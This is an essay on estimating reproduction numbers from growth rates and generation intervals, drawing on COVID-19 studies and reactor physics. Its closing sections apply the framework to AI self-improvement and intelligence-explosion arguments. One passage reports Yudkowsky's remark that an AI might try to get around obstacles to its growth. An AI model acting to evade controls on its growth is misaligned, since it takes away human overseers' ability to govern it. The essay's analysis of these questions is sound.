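Much of the disagreement was about how fast cases were growing, with implied rates from 0.09 to 0.25 per day. But Read's and Zhao's groups agreed on the growth rate and nearly agreed on the mean interval, yet published R₀ values of 3.8 and 5.47. Most of that gap comes from κ. If Zhao's group had assumed a κ of 0.5 instead of 0.2, its estimate would have been about 4.0.

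Park and colleagues pooled the seven studies with a statistical model that lets each quantity vary. They obtained a growth rate of 0.17 per day, a mean interval of 8.5 days and a κ of 0.50, which together give an R₀ of 3.0 with a 95% range of 2.1 to 4.6. That range is wider than the one for any single study except Zhao's. Each study had fixed κ at a single value between zero and one, although the pooled range for κ runs from 0.26 to 1.10.

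Uncertainty about the growth rate had the largest effect on R₀, and the choice of κ made some groups' results more sensitive to it than others'. Majumder's group assumed equal intervals, which make R₀ an exponential function of r. Replacing its single growth rate with the pooled estimate widened its R₀ range from 2.0–3.1 to 2.3–8.8. Uncertainty about the intervals matters more later in an epidemic, because additional case counts narrow the estimate of r while the shape of g may remain as uncertain as before. When Park and colleagues cut the uncertainty in r to a quarter, ignoring the uncertainty in the intervals made the R₀ ranges far too narrow.

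The seven studies behind their pooled figure drew on overlapping data, so treating them as separate makes the figure look more certain than it is. The formula also can't correct a biased growth rate. Zhao's group found that its estimate of the reproduction number fell from 5.47 to 3.30 if the share of cases that doctors reported had doubled within a few days in January.

Epidemics growing at different rates can also produce similar values of R. Later in 2020, Flaxman and colleagues assumed a mean interval of 6.5 days and estimated an average R₀ of about 3.8 across eleven European countries, broadly similar to the early figures from China. Park and colleagues calculated that this estimate implies cases were growing at 0.27 per day, well above the 0.17 they had found for Wuhan.

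### Delta against Alpha

In spring 2021 the Delta variant of the coronavirus was replacing Alpha in England, and the government wanted to know how much more transmissible it was. Dagpunar (2021), in *Interim estimates of increased transmissibility, growth rate, and reproduction number*, estimated each variant's daily cases by multiplying all confirmed cases by its share of sequenced samples. By mid-May, Delta cases were doubling every ten days and Alpha cases were halving about every two weeks. Because both rates were changing, Dagpunar calculated R from the renewal equation and the full series of daily counts. He assumed gamma-distributed generation intervals with the same mean and standard deviation for both variants, and repeated the calculation for six pairs of means and standard deviations that Ganyani and colleagues had estimated from infections in Singapore and Tianjin.

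| Mean interval (days) | Standard deviation (days) | R of Alpha | R of Delta | Delta's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.01 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 43% |
| 3.78 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.23 | 56% |
| 3.95 | 1.51 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 59% |
| 4.91 | 2.97 | 0.76 | 1.34 | 76% |
| 5.20 | 1.72 | 0.75 | 1.37 | 83% |
| 6.78 | 3.93 | 0.70 | 1.51 | 115% |

The same case counts support an advantage of 43% or 115%, depending on the generation interval. Stopping Delta would have required preventing a further 15% of transmission at one end of the table and 34% at the other.

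Almost all of this variation comes from the mean. The advantage rises steadily with the mean interval, even where the standard deviation falls, as it does between the fourth and fifth rows. Dagpunar also found that, for a given mean, changing the variability made relatively little difference. The bell-curve formula shows why. Dividing Delta's R by Alpha's gives

exp((r_D − r_A)T − ½σ²(r_D² − r_A²)),

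where r_D and r_A are the two growth rates. Variability lowers both reproduction numbers, whether cases are rising or falling. Delta was growing roughly as fast as Alpha was shrinking, so the two squares were similar and σ nearly dropped out. Park, Bolker and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control*, found the same insensitivity to κ whenever a new variant is growing and the old one is declining. If both are growing, the shape matters more.

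The assumption that both variants share one distribution is harder to defend. Some studies suggested that Delta multiplied faster inside the body and so had shorter generation intervals. If so, Delta's R was closer to one than the table shows, and part of its apparent advantage came from infecting people sooner. Park and colleagues considered a variant growing 0.1 per day faster than its rival, whose mean interval was five days. When they varied the variant's mean interval from two-thirds to one and a half times the rival's, its R ranged from 1.1 to 2.3 times the rival's, depending also on how fast the rival was spreading.

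Contact tracing offered a comparison that did not depend on growth rates. Public Health England found that 13.5% of the non-travelling contacts of Delta cases caught the virus, compared with 8.1% for Alpha. This is an advantage of 67% for Delta, which corresponds in Dagpunar's table to a mean interval between four and five days. The match is loose because the share of known contacts who become infected does not account for how many contacts each person has.

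## Why measured generation intervals mislead

Dagpunar used other researchers' estimates of the generation intervals for Alpha and Delta. Such estimates can be wrong even if contact tracers identify every infector correctly and date every infection to the day. The intervals that tracers find depend on how fast the epidemic is growing, how many people are still susceptible and what people are doing to avoid infection. Several of the resulting errors make estimates of R too low in a growing epidemic, and they can add up.

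### Looking forward and looking back

Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, distinguish three generation-interval distributions. The **intrinsic** distribution describes when infected people make contacts that would infect anyone susceptible. In a population that mixes at random, this is the g that belongs in the Euler–Lotka equation. For people infected on a given day, the **forward** distribution describes how long they took to infect others, and the **backward** distribution describes how much earlier their infectors had been infected.

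In the invented outbreak of seven people, A has forward intervals of five and seven days, and G has a backward interval of six days. Every interval has an infector and an infectee, so it counts once as a forward interval and once as a backward interval. The two distributions differ because the forward one groups the intervals by the date the infector was infected, and the backward one groups them by the date the infectee was infected.

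The forward distribution for people infected on day s is proportional to g(a) S(s + a), where S is the fraction of the population still susceptible. When S is falling, a contact late in an infection is more likely to be with someone who has already had the disease, so transmissions tend to come early. At the start of an epidemic S barely changes, so the forward distribution matches g.

The backward distribution on day t is proportional to g(a) b(t − a), where b(t − a) is the number of people infected a days earlier. In a growing epidemic, recently infected people outnumber those infected long ago, so a new patient's infector probably caught the disease recently. In a shrinking epidemic, the bias is toward infectors who caught it longer ago.

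Champredon and Dushoff simulated a whole epidemic with a mean intrinsic generation interval of 8.3 days. The mean backward interval started near zero and rose throughout, ending far above 8.3 days. The mean forward interval was close to 8.3 days at the beginning and end but dipped in the middle, when the number of susceptible people was falling fastest. Forward intervals from the first weeks would therefore be the best to use, but tracers usually start from a new patient and look for the infector, which gives backward intervals.

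### How growth shortens traced intervals

When cases grow at a steady rate r, b(t − a) equals b(t) e^(−ra), so the backward distribution is proportional to g(a) e^(−ra). By the Euler–Lotka equation, that product adds up to 1/R over all ages. The backward distribution is therefore

R g(a) e^(−ra).

In the earlier example, with intervals of two and six days and cases growing at 0.2 per day, a tracer who found every infector would report that 69% of intervals last two days, although each person causes only half of their infections that early. Putting the traced shares into the Euler–Lotka equation gives an R of 1.80 instead of 2.06. This discounts for growth twice, because growth has already made late transmissions under-represented in the traced intervals.

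The same thing happens with smoother distributions. Suppose the intrinsic intervals follow a gamma distribution with a mean of five days and a shape parameter of 4, so κ is 0.25. If r is 0.2 per day, the two distributions compare as follows.

| | Intrinsic intervals | Backward intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 days | 4 days |
| Share under 3 days | 22% | 35% |
| Share over 8 days | 12% | 4% |
| R from the gamma formula | 2.44 | 2.07 |
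| Transmission that control must prevent | 59% | 52% |

A city that relied on the backward intervals and prevented 52% of transmission would still have an R of about 1.18, so the epidemic would keep growing.

Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, worked through a case based on Ebola in West Africa, with gamma-distributed intervals averaging 15 days and a true R of 1.7. The backward intervals averaged 12.6 days and gave an R of 1.57, which is 8% too low. The error is larger in the five-day example, at 15%, because cases there grow more within one generation.

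The correction is simple if the intervals follow a gamma distribution. Britton and Scalia Tomba show that the backward distribution is then a gamma distribution with the same shape, but with its rate (the shape divided by the mean) increased by r. Subtracting r from the backward rate therefore recovers g. In the example, the backward rate is 4/4, or 1 per day. Subtracting 0.2 leaves 0.8, so the intrinsic mean is 4/0.8, or five days.

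We can also get R without assuming any shape. Multiplying the backward distribution by e^(ra) cancels the discount and leaves R g(a), which adds up to R. So R is the average of e^(ra) over the backward intervals. For the two-and-six-day disease, that average is 0.69 × e^0.4 + 0.31 × e^1.2, or 2.06. However, this average gives the most weight to the longest intervals, which are also the rarest in the data, so Britton and Scalia Tomba prefer to assume a shape.

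Researchers often pool all the intervals found so far, whether tracers worked forward from the infector or backward from the person infected. The pool is still biased, because it leaves out transmissions that haven't happened yet. If the investigators of the seven-person outbreak had stopped on 10 March, they would have recorded intervals of five, seven and four days, with a mean of 5.3, and missed the later ones of six, eight and six. A list of AI advances that have already led to further advances would favour short intervals in the same way. During steady growth, a pooled sample has the same distribution as the backward intervals, so it needs the same correction.

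Subtracting r no longer works once the growth rate changes. Champredon and Dushoff suggest using a model of the epidemic to calculate the backward intervals expected on each date, then adjusting the model until their mean and variance match those of the traced intervals. In a test on simulated data, this method fitted much better than treating the traced intervals as intrinsic.

### Symptoms in place of infections

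Because few patients know when they caught the disease, tracers often work from symptoms instead. The **serial interval** runs from the start of the infector's symptoms to the start of the infectee's. The Japanese household data that Wallinga and Lipsitch used for influenza were serial intervals. Each one is related to a generation interval by

serial interval = generation interval + infectee's incubation period − infector's incubation period,

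where the incubation period is the time from infection to symptoms. A serial interval can even be negative, if someone passes on the disease before feeling ill and the infectee develops symptoms first.

If the two incubation periods come from the same distribution, their average difference is zero, so serial and generation intervals have the same mean. Britton and Scalia Tomba found that serial intervals still vary more than generation intervals in every standard model they knew of, except under special assumptions. This extra variation lowers the calculated R. In their Ebola example, R is 4.8% too low if the standard deviation is 1.5 times the true value, and 9.6% too low if it is double.

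This seems odd, because every onset of symptoms leads to later onsets just as every infection leads to later infections. Both series grow at the same rate, so both should give the same R. *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers* (Park, Sun and colleagues, 2020) resolved the discrepancy by grouping serial intervals by the date the *infector's* symptoms began. In a growing epidemic, people who fall ill on the same day are more likely to have caught the disease recently, so their incubation periods are shorter than average. The incubation periods of the people they infect have no such bias.

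If r is 0.2 per day and symptoms start two days after infection in half of all people and six days after in the other half, independently of their generation intervals, then 69% of infectors whose symptoms start today had the two-day incubation period. Their mean incubation period is 3.2 days, compared with four for the people they infect, so serial intervals are on average about 0.8 days longer than generation intervals. The longer mean raises the calculated R, but serial intervals also vary more than generation intervals, which lowers it by exactly as much. In the Euler–Lotka integral, the infectees' incubation periods multiply the average discount factor by 0.486 and the infectors' multiply it by 2.06, for a product of one. Park and colleagues proved that the effects also cancel when incubation periods and generation intervals are correlated.

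So serial intervals can replace generation intervals in the equation if they are forward intervals from the early phase of steady growth. Other serial intervals can give very different answers. Du and colleagues collected 468 transmission events reported in China outside Hubei province between 21 January and 8 February 2020. Pooling them all, they found a mean serial interval of 3.96 days and estimated an R₀ of 1.32. Park and colleagues used only the events in which the infector had fallen ill by 17 January, before the intervals began to shorten. They obtained an R₀ of 2.6 if cases had been doubling every eight days and 3.4 if every six days. Stopping the epidemic would have required preventing 24% of transmission according to the pooled estimate, but 62% or 71% according to the corrected ones.

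Tracers also have to decide who infected whom. In the Ebola data that Britton and Scalia Tomba used, only about a quarter of traced patients had a single possible infector. Keeping only those patients selects for short incubation periods, because people who take longer to fall ill have more time to meet a second infectious person. In their example, this made the mean generation interval 3.3 days too short and R 12% too low. Always choosing the most recent contact also makes the intervals too short, while always choosing the earliest makes them too long. Britton and Scalia Tomba instead keep every patient and estimate the chance of infection at each contact together with the incubation period. They calculated that backward tracing, variable serial intervals and single-infector data could together make R 23% too low.

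### Measures that change the interval

The distribution g can change during an epidemic. *Modelling preventive measures and their effect on generation times in emerging epidemics* (Favero, Scalia Tomba and Britton, 2022) distinguishes measures that change g from those that don't. If everyone halves their contacts or wears a mask, transmission falls by the same proportion at every age of infection, so R falls but the share of transmissions at each age stays the same. Vaccination also leaves g unchanged in the paper's model. Isolating people with symptoms shortens the interval, as do mass screening and contact tracing, which find infected people sooner.

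Favero and colleagues calculated the size of the effect in a model that resembles COVID-19 but isn't fitted to data. In the model, people with symptoms reduce their contacts by 20% on their own, and by 80% under isolation rules. The last column gives the R you would get from the current growth rate and the interval distribution from before any measures.

| Measures | r (per day) | Mean interval (days) | True R | R from the old distribution |
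|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 7.38 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Isolation | 0.15 | 6.31 | 2.29 | 2.60 |
| Isolation and contact tracing | 0.10 | 6.12 | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| Isolation, tracing and screening | 0.09 | 6.17 | 1.67 | 1.84 |

The old intervals are too long, so R comes out too high while cases are growing. The error shrinks as r approaches zero. Applying an interval from a place with strict control measures to one with mild measures causes the opposite error. Favero and colleagues note that several influential studies of COVID-19 in other countries used intervals from Shenzhen in early 2020, when China was isolating patients and tracing contacts intensively. Re-estimating the interval whenever control measures change, or including their effect in the model, corrects these errors.

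It can be hard to tell how much of a change in the interval comes from control measures. Ali and colleagues found that the mean forward serial interval in China fell from 7.8 to 2.6 days in early 2020 and attributed this to faster isolation. But isolation delays explained only about half the variation in their data. Park and colleagues point out that serial intervals would have shortened anyway as growth slowed and reversed, because infectors who fell ill later had, on average, longer incubation periods and so more time to infect others before symptoms began.

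### Households and contact networks

Most people meet the same few others every day, and they can infect each of them only once. Someone who infects the rest of their household in the first two days of being infectious cannot infect them again on the fifth. This local depletion shortens realized intervals even when nearly everyone in the wider population is still susceptible.

*Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* (Park, Champredon and Dushoff, 2020) illustrates this effect with an Ebola-like disease that has a latent period of 11.4 days and an infectious period of five days. If an infectious person makes infectious contact with each acquaintance every four days on average, successful transmissions are timed as though the infectious period were only 2.2 days, and the mean generation interval falls from 16.4 to 13.6 days. The paper uses a high contact rate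 to make the effect easy to see. Acquaintances can also catch the disease from one another, which shortens the intervals further.

Correcting for this shortening by using the intrinsic distribution makes the R calculated from r too high. The repeated contacts produce no new cases, so the epidemic's growth reflects the shorter intervals. Park and colleagues therefore recommend correcting for transmissions that haven't happened yet but not for the effects of the network. In their simulations on a real contact network, this gave the right R.

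Intervals measured in households can be much shorter than the intrinsic generation interval. *Estimation of the incubation period and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* used 9,724 infections in 3,545 households in the Italian province of Reggio Emilia in 2021. The average household serial interval was 2.4 days for Alpha and 2.7 days for Delta, but the estimated intrinsic generation intervals averaged 7.1 and 6.5 days. The order of the two variants also reversed, with Delta having the shorter intrinsic estimate, although the uncertainty ranges for the intrinsic means overlap widely.

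Growth bias and local depletion can both affect comparisons between variants. In December 2021, Omicron was spreading in the Netherlands while Delta was declining. *Shorter serial intervals in SARS-CoV-2 cases with Omicron BA.1 variant* reported a mean incubation period of 3.2 days for presumed Omicron cases and 4.4 days for Delta, as well as shorter serial intervals for Omicron. The incubation periods came from people who already had symptoms, so growth made Omicron's look too short and decline made Delta's look too long. If Omicron was growing at 0.15 per day and Delta was shrinking at 0.05, the gamma correction gives a mean incubation period of 4.1 days for both variants.

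Omicron's estimated generation interval is still shorter than Delta's after allowing for growth, at about 3.0 days against 3.8. Local depletion may be part of the reason, because a variant that spreads more easily infects the people around a patient sooner and leaves fewer to infect later. If so, the difference depends partly on how people live and who is immune, and could be larger or smaller in another country.

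Kollepara, Poletto and Miller (2026), in *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times*, examined what happens when researchers carry an interval from one population to another. They imagined two populations, only one of which traces contacts. In both, people have lasting contacts, and some have many more than others. For the infection they modelled, with a constant chance of recovery, the R of the first population is

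R = 1/(1 − rT_b),

where T_b is the mean backward interval. Researchers can observe both r and T_b, so they get the right R even if they wrongly assume that people mix at random. Their estimate of the intrinsic interval is wrong, but in that population the error cancels.

In the second population it doesn't. Suppose everyone has at least one contact and numbers of contacts follow an inverse-square law, up to 70 in the first population and 30 in the second. If cases in both grow by 0.5 per average infectious period, the formulas of Kollepara and colleagues give a true R of 1.39 in the second population. Researchers who assume random mixing and borrow the first population's interval get 1.45. Researchers who account for lasting contacts, but assume everyone has the average number for their population, get 1.26. The second estimate is worse, despite using more information, because it leaves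 out the few people with very many contacts. With about three contacts each, fast growth requires a high chance of transmission per contact. The researchers therefore attribute too much of the short interval to repeated contacts and infer an infectious period more than three times too long.

To correct this fully, researchers would need to know how contacts vary in both populations, and they rarely do. They can avoid the problem by measuring r and the intervals in the same place.

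### Different kinds of patient

Contact tracers find people with symptoms more easily than people without. If the two groups take different times to infect others, the traced intervals represent only one of them. Suppose that half of infected people have symptoms and infect others after exactly five days, while the rest have no symptoms and infect others after exactly ten. Both groups infect the same number of people, everyone mixes at random, and cases grow at 0.1 per day. Using only the symptomatic group's intervals gives an R of 1.65, but the correct value is 2.05. Stopping growth would therefore require preventing 51% of transmission rather than the 39% implied by the lower estimate.

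*Inferring the reproduction number using the renewal equation in heterogeneous epidemics* (Green, Ferguson and Cori, 2022) gives the general correction. It averages the groups' generation interval distributions, weighting each group by its share of new infections multiplied by the average number of people each member infects. If the groups missing from the data have longer intervals, the uncorrected R is too low in a growing epidemic and too high in a shrinking one. If they have shorter intervals, both errors reverse.

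The size of the error depends on how much transmission the missing group causes. In the most extreme case Green and colleagues considered, people without symptoms had intervals twice as long and caused all the transmission, and the true R was up to three times the uncorrected estimate. Leaving out people who isolate had a smaller effect, because they infect fewer others and so count for less in the average. It made little difference to estimates for Ebola in Guinea or COVID-19 in Britain. For vaccinated people, the error is largest if they mostly meet unvaccinated people, and disappears if the two groups never meet.

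### Missing cases

Errors in the measured generation intervals can change the size of R but cannot move it across one, whereas errors in the case counts can do so if they change the sign of r.

If doctors report a constant share of infections, the missing cases don't change r or the R calculated from it. But a contact tracer who counts R directly, and finds only half of the people each patient infected, will report half the true R.

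The growth rate of reported cases is the growth rate of infections plus the growth rate of the share of infections reported. Suppose infections are growing at 0.1 per day and new testing sites raise the reported share from 10% to 20% over two weeks. This doubling adds about 0.05 per day, so reported cases grow at about 0.15 per day. With the five-day gamma intervals from earlier, the calculated R is 1.98 instead of 1.60. If infections had not been growing, reported cases would still have grown at about 0.05 per day, and the calculated R would have been above one. When laboratories reach capacity during a large outbreak, the reported share falls and the calculated R is too low.

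Researchers who know how the reported share changed can divide the counts by it. Otherwise they can use a series that testing affects less. Green and colleagues estimated R for Britain from deaths, because the share of deaths that officials recorded changed less while the country was building up its testing. Deaths lag infections by roughly three weeks, since people took about five and a half days to develop symptoms, and those who died did so another 13 to 18 days later on average.

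## Several loops of different length at once

One person can pass on a disease in several ways, some much slower than others. A patient might infect relatives within days and also contaminate a well, from which other people catch the disease weeks later. The generation intervals then fall into separate clusters, and their mean can lie between the clusters, where there are no intervals.

### One equation for all the routes

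Let Rᵢ be the average number of people someone infects by route i, and gᵢ(a) the distribution of intervals for that route. Someone infected a days ago now infects others at a rate equal to the sum of Rᵢ gᵢ(a) over all the routes. Putting this sum into the renewal equation gives

Σ Rᵢ φᵢ(r) = 1, where φᵢ(r) = ∫ gᵢ(a) e^(−ra) da.

The overall R is the sum of the Rᵢ. Each term Rᵢ φᵢ(r) is the share of today's new infections that came by route i, so the terms add up to one. Faster growth lowers every φᵢ, especially for the slow routes.

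Suppose a disease spreads by contact after exactly three days and through wells after exactly sixty days. The last column of the table shows the R calculated from the growth rate r and the true mean interval T with the simple formula R = 1 + rT.

| R by contact | R through wells | Total R | Doubling time | Today's infections that came through wells | 1 + rT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 52 days | 14% | 1.23 |
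| 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 11 days | 0.7% | 1.91 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 10.7 days | 1.2% | 2.43 |

In the first row, neither route could sustain the outbreak alone. Growth depends on the slow infections through the wells, and closing the wells would stop it. In the second row, contact alone is enough. The total R is only a quarter higher than in the first row, but cases grow almost five times as fast. Closing the wells would lengthen the doubling time only from 11 days to 11.4. The mean interval is still 14.4 days, because a fifth of the infections each person causes take sixty days. Those late infections hardly affect the growth rate, so a formula that relies on the mean gives far too high an R.

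Doubling transmission through the wells, as in the third row, raises R from 1.5 to 1.8 but changes the growth rate by only 3%, less than the error in most estimates of r. Even an epidemiologist who knew both delays exactly couldn't use case counts to distinguish the second outbreak from the third. The difference would matter for control. If contact transmission fell by a quarter, the second outbreak would double every 52 days and the third would grow considerably faster.

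### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Nuclear reactors are a real case with much more extreme delays. *Space and time correlations for diffusion models* (2022) treats epidemics and fission chains as examples of the same kind of process, in which some births are immediate and others are delayed.

In a reactor, the individuals are neutrons. A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, releasing two or three new neutrons, which may split further nuclei. Other neutrons escape or are absorbed by other materials. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, so k is the reactor's R. At k = 1 the reactor is "critical" and the chain reaction holds steady.

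More than 99% of the new neutrons are **prompt**, meaning that they come out at the moment of fission. The rest are **delayed**. They come from fragments of the split nucleus, some of which decay seconds or minutes later and release a neutron as they do so. Three constants describe the two routes in a simplified reactor:

- β = 0.0065, the share of neutrons that are delayed;
- λ = 0.08 per second, the rate at which the fragments decay, for an average delay of 12.5 seconds;
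- ℓ = 0.0001 seconds, the average time from a neutron's release to the fission it causes.

These values agree with *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019), a training course from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The mean generation interval is ℓ + β/λ, or about 0.081 seconds. A worked example in *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, from the US Department of Energy (DOE), gives the same figure with half the prompt time, 0.00005 seconds, because the mean depends almost entirely on the small number of delayed neutrons.

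### The inhour equation

Reactor physicists also infer how many offspring a neutron has from how fast the reactor's power grows, because the growth is much easier to measure. They use the **inhour equation**, named after "inverse hours". According to an IAEA manual for research reactors, one inhour was originally the excess over criticality that makes power grow by a factor of e in an hour.

The equation follows from the multi-route formula. The prompt route has a reproduction number of k(1 − β). If its intervals are exponentially distributed with mean ℓ, its discount factor is 1/(1 + rℓ). The delayed route has a reproduction number of kβ and an extra waiting time, which multiplies the discount factor by λ/(λ + r). Setting the sum of the two terms to one gives

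k(1 − β)/(1 + rℓ) + kβλ/((1 + rℓ)(λ + r)) = 1,

and rearranging it gives

1 − 1/k = rΛ + βr/(λ + r).

Here Λ is ℓ/k, which is nearly equal to ℓ when k is close to one. Physicists call the left-hand side the **reactivity**, ρ. It is the share of neutrons that a reactor operator would have to absorb to stop the growth, and for an epidemic the same expression is the share of transmission that control measures must prevent.

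Garland's *Reactor Physics* derives the same equation from the balance of neutrons and decaying fragments, with six groups of fragments instead of one. Gross and Marable (1960) derived an inhour equation by requiring that the reactor's neutrons balance overall. For a reactor whose reactivity is changing, Garland gives a second method that uses the full history of its power. This corresponds to calculating R(t) from an epidemic's full history of cases.

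### Two reactors with nearly the same k

The table gives solutions to the inhour equation for five levels of reactivity. The growth time, 1/r, is the time in which power rises by a factor of e.

| Reactivity, ρ | True k | Growth time | Share of new neutrons that are delayed | 1 + rT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 1.0010 | 69 seconds | 0.55% | 1.0012 |
| 0.0030 | 1.0030 | 15 seconds | 0.35% | 1.0056 |
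| 0.0050 | 1.0050 | 3.8 seconds | 0.15% | 1.021 |
| 0.0065 | 1.0065 | 0.45 seconds | 0.02% | 1.18 |
| 0.0075 | 1.0076 | 0.095 seconds | 0.005% | 1.85 |

From the first row to the last, k rises by less than 0.7%, but r rises about 720-fold, from 0.0145 to 10.5 per second. This happens because the delayed neutrons limit the growth rate until ρ passes β, when the prompt neutrons can multiply without them. Garland describes this threshold, **prompt criticality**, as a condition "to be avoided above all else", because no mechanical control system could respond in time.

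In the first reactor, the mean interval gives a fair estimate of k, though it overstates the excess over one by 18%. In the last, it gives 1.85 instead of 1.0076, so an operator who relied on it would try to absorb 46% of the neutrons when 0.75% would be enough. Only about one new neutron in 20,000 is delayed in that reactor, so hardly any of the neutrons that produce the growth have intervals near the mean of 0.081 seconds.

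Even the first row is less accurate than its rT of 0.0012 would suggest, because the delays vary so widely. Their squared coefficient of variation, κ, is about 300 for these neutrons, compared with values between zero and one for the epidemic formulas. For ordinary diseases, the shape of the distribution doesn't matter when rT is this small. When routes differ as much as they do here, the mean is reliable only if there is little growth during the *longest* delay that matters. Using the correct κ in the gamma formula greatly improves the estimates, to 1.0010 for the first reactor and 1.018 for the last, but the last reactor's excess over 1 is still more than twice its true size.

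Treating all the delayed neutrons as one group also makes the calculated growth time less accurate. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, another DOE text, lists six groups of fragments with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. With all six groups, the growth time at a reactivity of 0.001 is about 55 seconds, compared with 69 seconds for a single group. DOE's *Effective Delayed Neutron Precursor Decay Constant* explains that short-lived fragments carry more weight when power is rising. Engineers who want to keep the simpler equation therefore raise λ from 0.08 to about 0.1 per second in that case, which also gives 55 seconds.

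The inhour equation, like the Euler–Lotka equation, requires steady growth. If an operator suddenly raises the reactivity of a critical reactor from zero to 0.001, power first grows at a rate of 10 per second, nearly the rate in the last row of the table. Within about a tenth of a second, power has risen by 18% and the slow growth takes over. Physicists call this initial rise the prompt jump. Anyone who measured only the jump could conclude that power grows by a factor of e in a tenth of a second, when sustained growth by that factor takes 69 seconds. A sudden improvement in one fast route of AI research could likewise produce a burst of progress that doesn't last.

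### The Chicago pile and self-improving AI

The first human-made critical chain reaction took place at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a uranium and graphite pile built by Enrico Fermi's team. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) used it to introduce the question of whether self-improving AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion. The pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. (With the constants above, a two-minute doubling implies a k of about 1.0004.) Prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946. If they had given 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

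Yudkowsky then describes three possibilities for AI. With k below one, attempts at self-improvement die out. With k slightly above one, growth speeds up gradually, as part of the wider economy. In the third case, an AI is "prompt critical", meaning it can reinvest its gains quickly, for instance by rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories.

Like the pile, a process with fast and slow routes has two thresholds, one where all the routes together can sustain growth and another where the fast routes can sustain it alone. Slow growth after the first threshold is not evidence that growth will stay slow after the second. This follows from the multi-route equation, so it would also hold for AI research if AI research has fast and slow routes and meets the equation's other conditions.

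The gap between the thresholds depends on the share β of all offspring that come by slow routes, because the fast routes can sustain themselves once R exceeds 1/(1 − β). For uranium, that is 1.0065. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasises how narrow this margin is. But the margin is narrow because so few neutrons are delayed. If half of all AI progress came by slow routes, R would have to reach 2 before the fast ones could sustain themselves. We can't learn from the pile which figure is closer for AI, or whether R is near one.

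Yudkowsky says in a footnote that "no argument by analogy is intended", and in an earlier blog post, *Cascades Cycles Insight*, he calls the comparison inexact. He also points out that uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out, whereas an AI might try to get around obstacles to its growth.

Fermi could stop short of the second threshold because his team understood the delays. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the atomic bomb project, describes an experiment in which physicists bombarded a sample using a cyclotron, switched it off and counted the neutrons that kept coming. This delayed emission had half-lives of about 57, 24, 7 and 2.5 seconds. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* acknowledges that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well.

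Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, takes the comparison further and argues that delays keep AI self-improvement slow enough for human institutions to govern, and that those delays are eroding. Reactor physics can't show whether they are, but the inhour equation distinguishes between delays getting shorter and a smaller share of the process being delayed. In the reactor with a reactivity of 0.001, the growth time would fall from 69 seconds to 7 if the fragments decayed ten times as fast. It would fall to 0.2 seconds if the delays stayed the same length but only 0.05% of neutrons were delayed, because the prompt neutrons could then sustain the reaction alone. Building chip factories faster would resemble the first change, and needing new factories less would resemble the second. Neither changes k, and if k were below one, both would only make the reaction die out sooner.

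## What would count as an individual and its offspring in AI research

AI research has no unit as obvious as a neutron or an infected person, which can be counted and nearly always has an identifiable predecessor. AI systems can help to design chips, make training cheaper or improve the software around a model, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that some of these feedback loops have no clear discrete generations. Calculating R therefore requires first deciding what counts as an individual, and that choice can change the result from just above one to more than a thousand.

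### What the equation requires of a unit

The renewal equation multiplies numbers of individuals by their average offspring, which makes sense only for a unit with three properties.

- People can count it. Two observers with the same records should find the same number of births each month, whatever a company chooses to call its products.
- Each individual has identifiable parents. Observers don't need to trace every one, but without parents there are no generation intervals. If individuals have several parents, observers also need a rule for sharing the credit. Demographers avoid this problem by counting only mothers and daughters, since crediting every child in full to both parents would double R.
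- Two count as twice one. Two infected people cause, on average, twice as many infections as one, as long as susceptible people are plentiful.

### Four candidates

Model releases are easy to list. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Thirteen models set a new record on it between September 2024 and June 2026, five in the first half of that period and eight in the second. If every generation interval is six months, this growth gives an R of about 1.3. But the count treats GPT-5 Pro, which raised the record by 0.3 points, as equal to o1, which raised it by 6.

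A company can also raise the count without making more progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, describes a hypothetical laboratory that could release a powerful model in one step or as a hundred small upgrades. Conversely, if every model led to exactly one better successor, R would stay at one however large the improvements were. A new model's parentage is also unclear, since several earlier models and many people may have written its code.

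Running copies of a model work better as individuals in one respect, because two identical copies working on separate tasks do about twice the work of one. But copies don't produce other copies; people, or programs acting for them, start a new copy when they have work for it and a chip to run it on. The copies' research may eventually lead to a better model, and then someone has to decide how many old copies are equal to one new copy.

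*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this exchange rate. It multiplies the computing power that runs the AI researchers by capability raised to a power γ, where capability is the exponential of the ECI. Existing estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. With those values, one copy of a model that scores ten points higher on the ECI is worth between 4.5 and 20 copies of the lower-scoring model, if both need the same computing power. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimates are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks and models. Even when the copies are identical, doubling their number may not double the research they produce, because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts.

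Research ideas, such as improvements to training algorithms, seem to descend from earlier ideas. Many have several parents, though a rule for sharing credit could deal with that. The harder problem is that their effects aren't additive. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power. Doubling the efficiency of one process cuts the total computing power needed by 25%, but doubling it again cuts what remains by only 17%. Some algorithms also have little room left to improve. One that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can double only once, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

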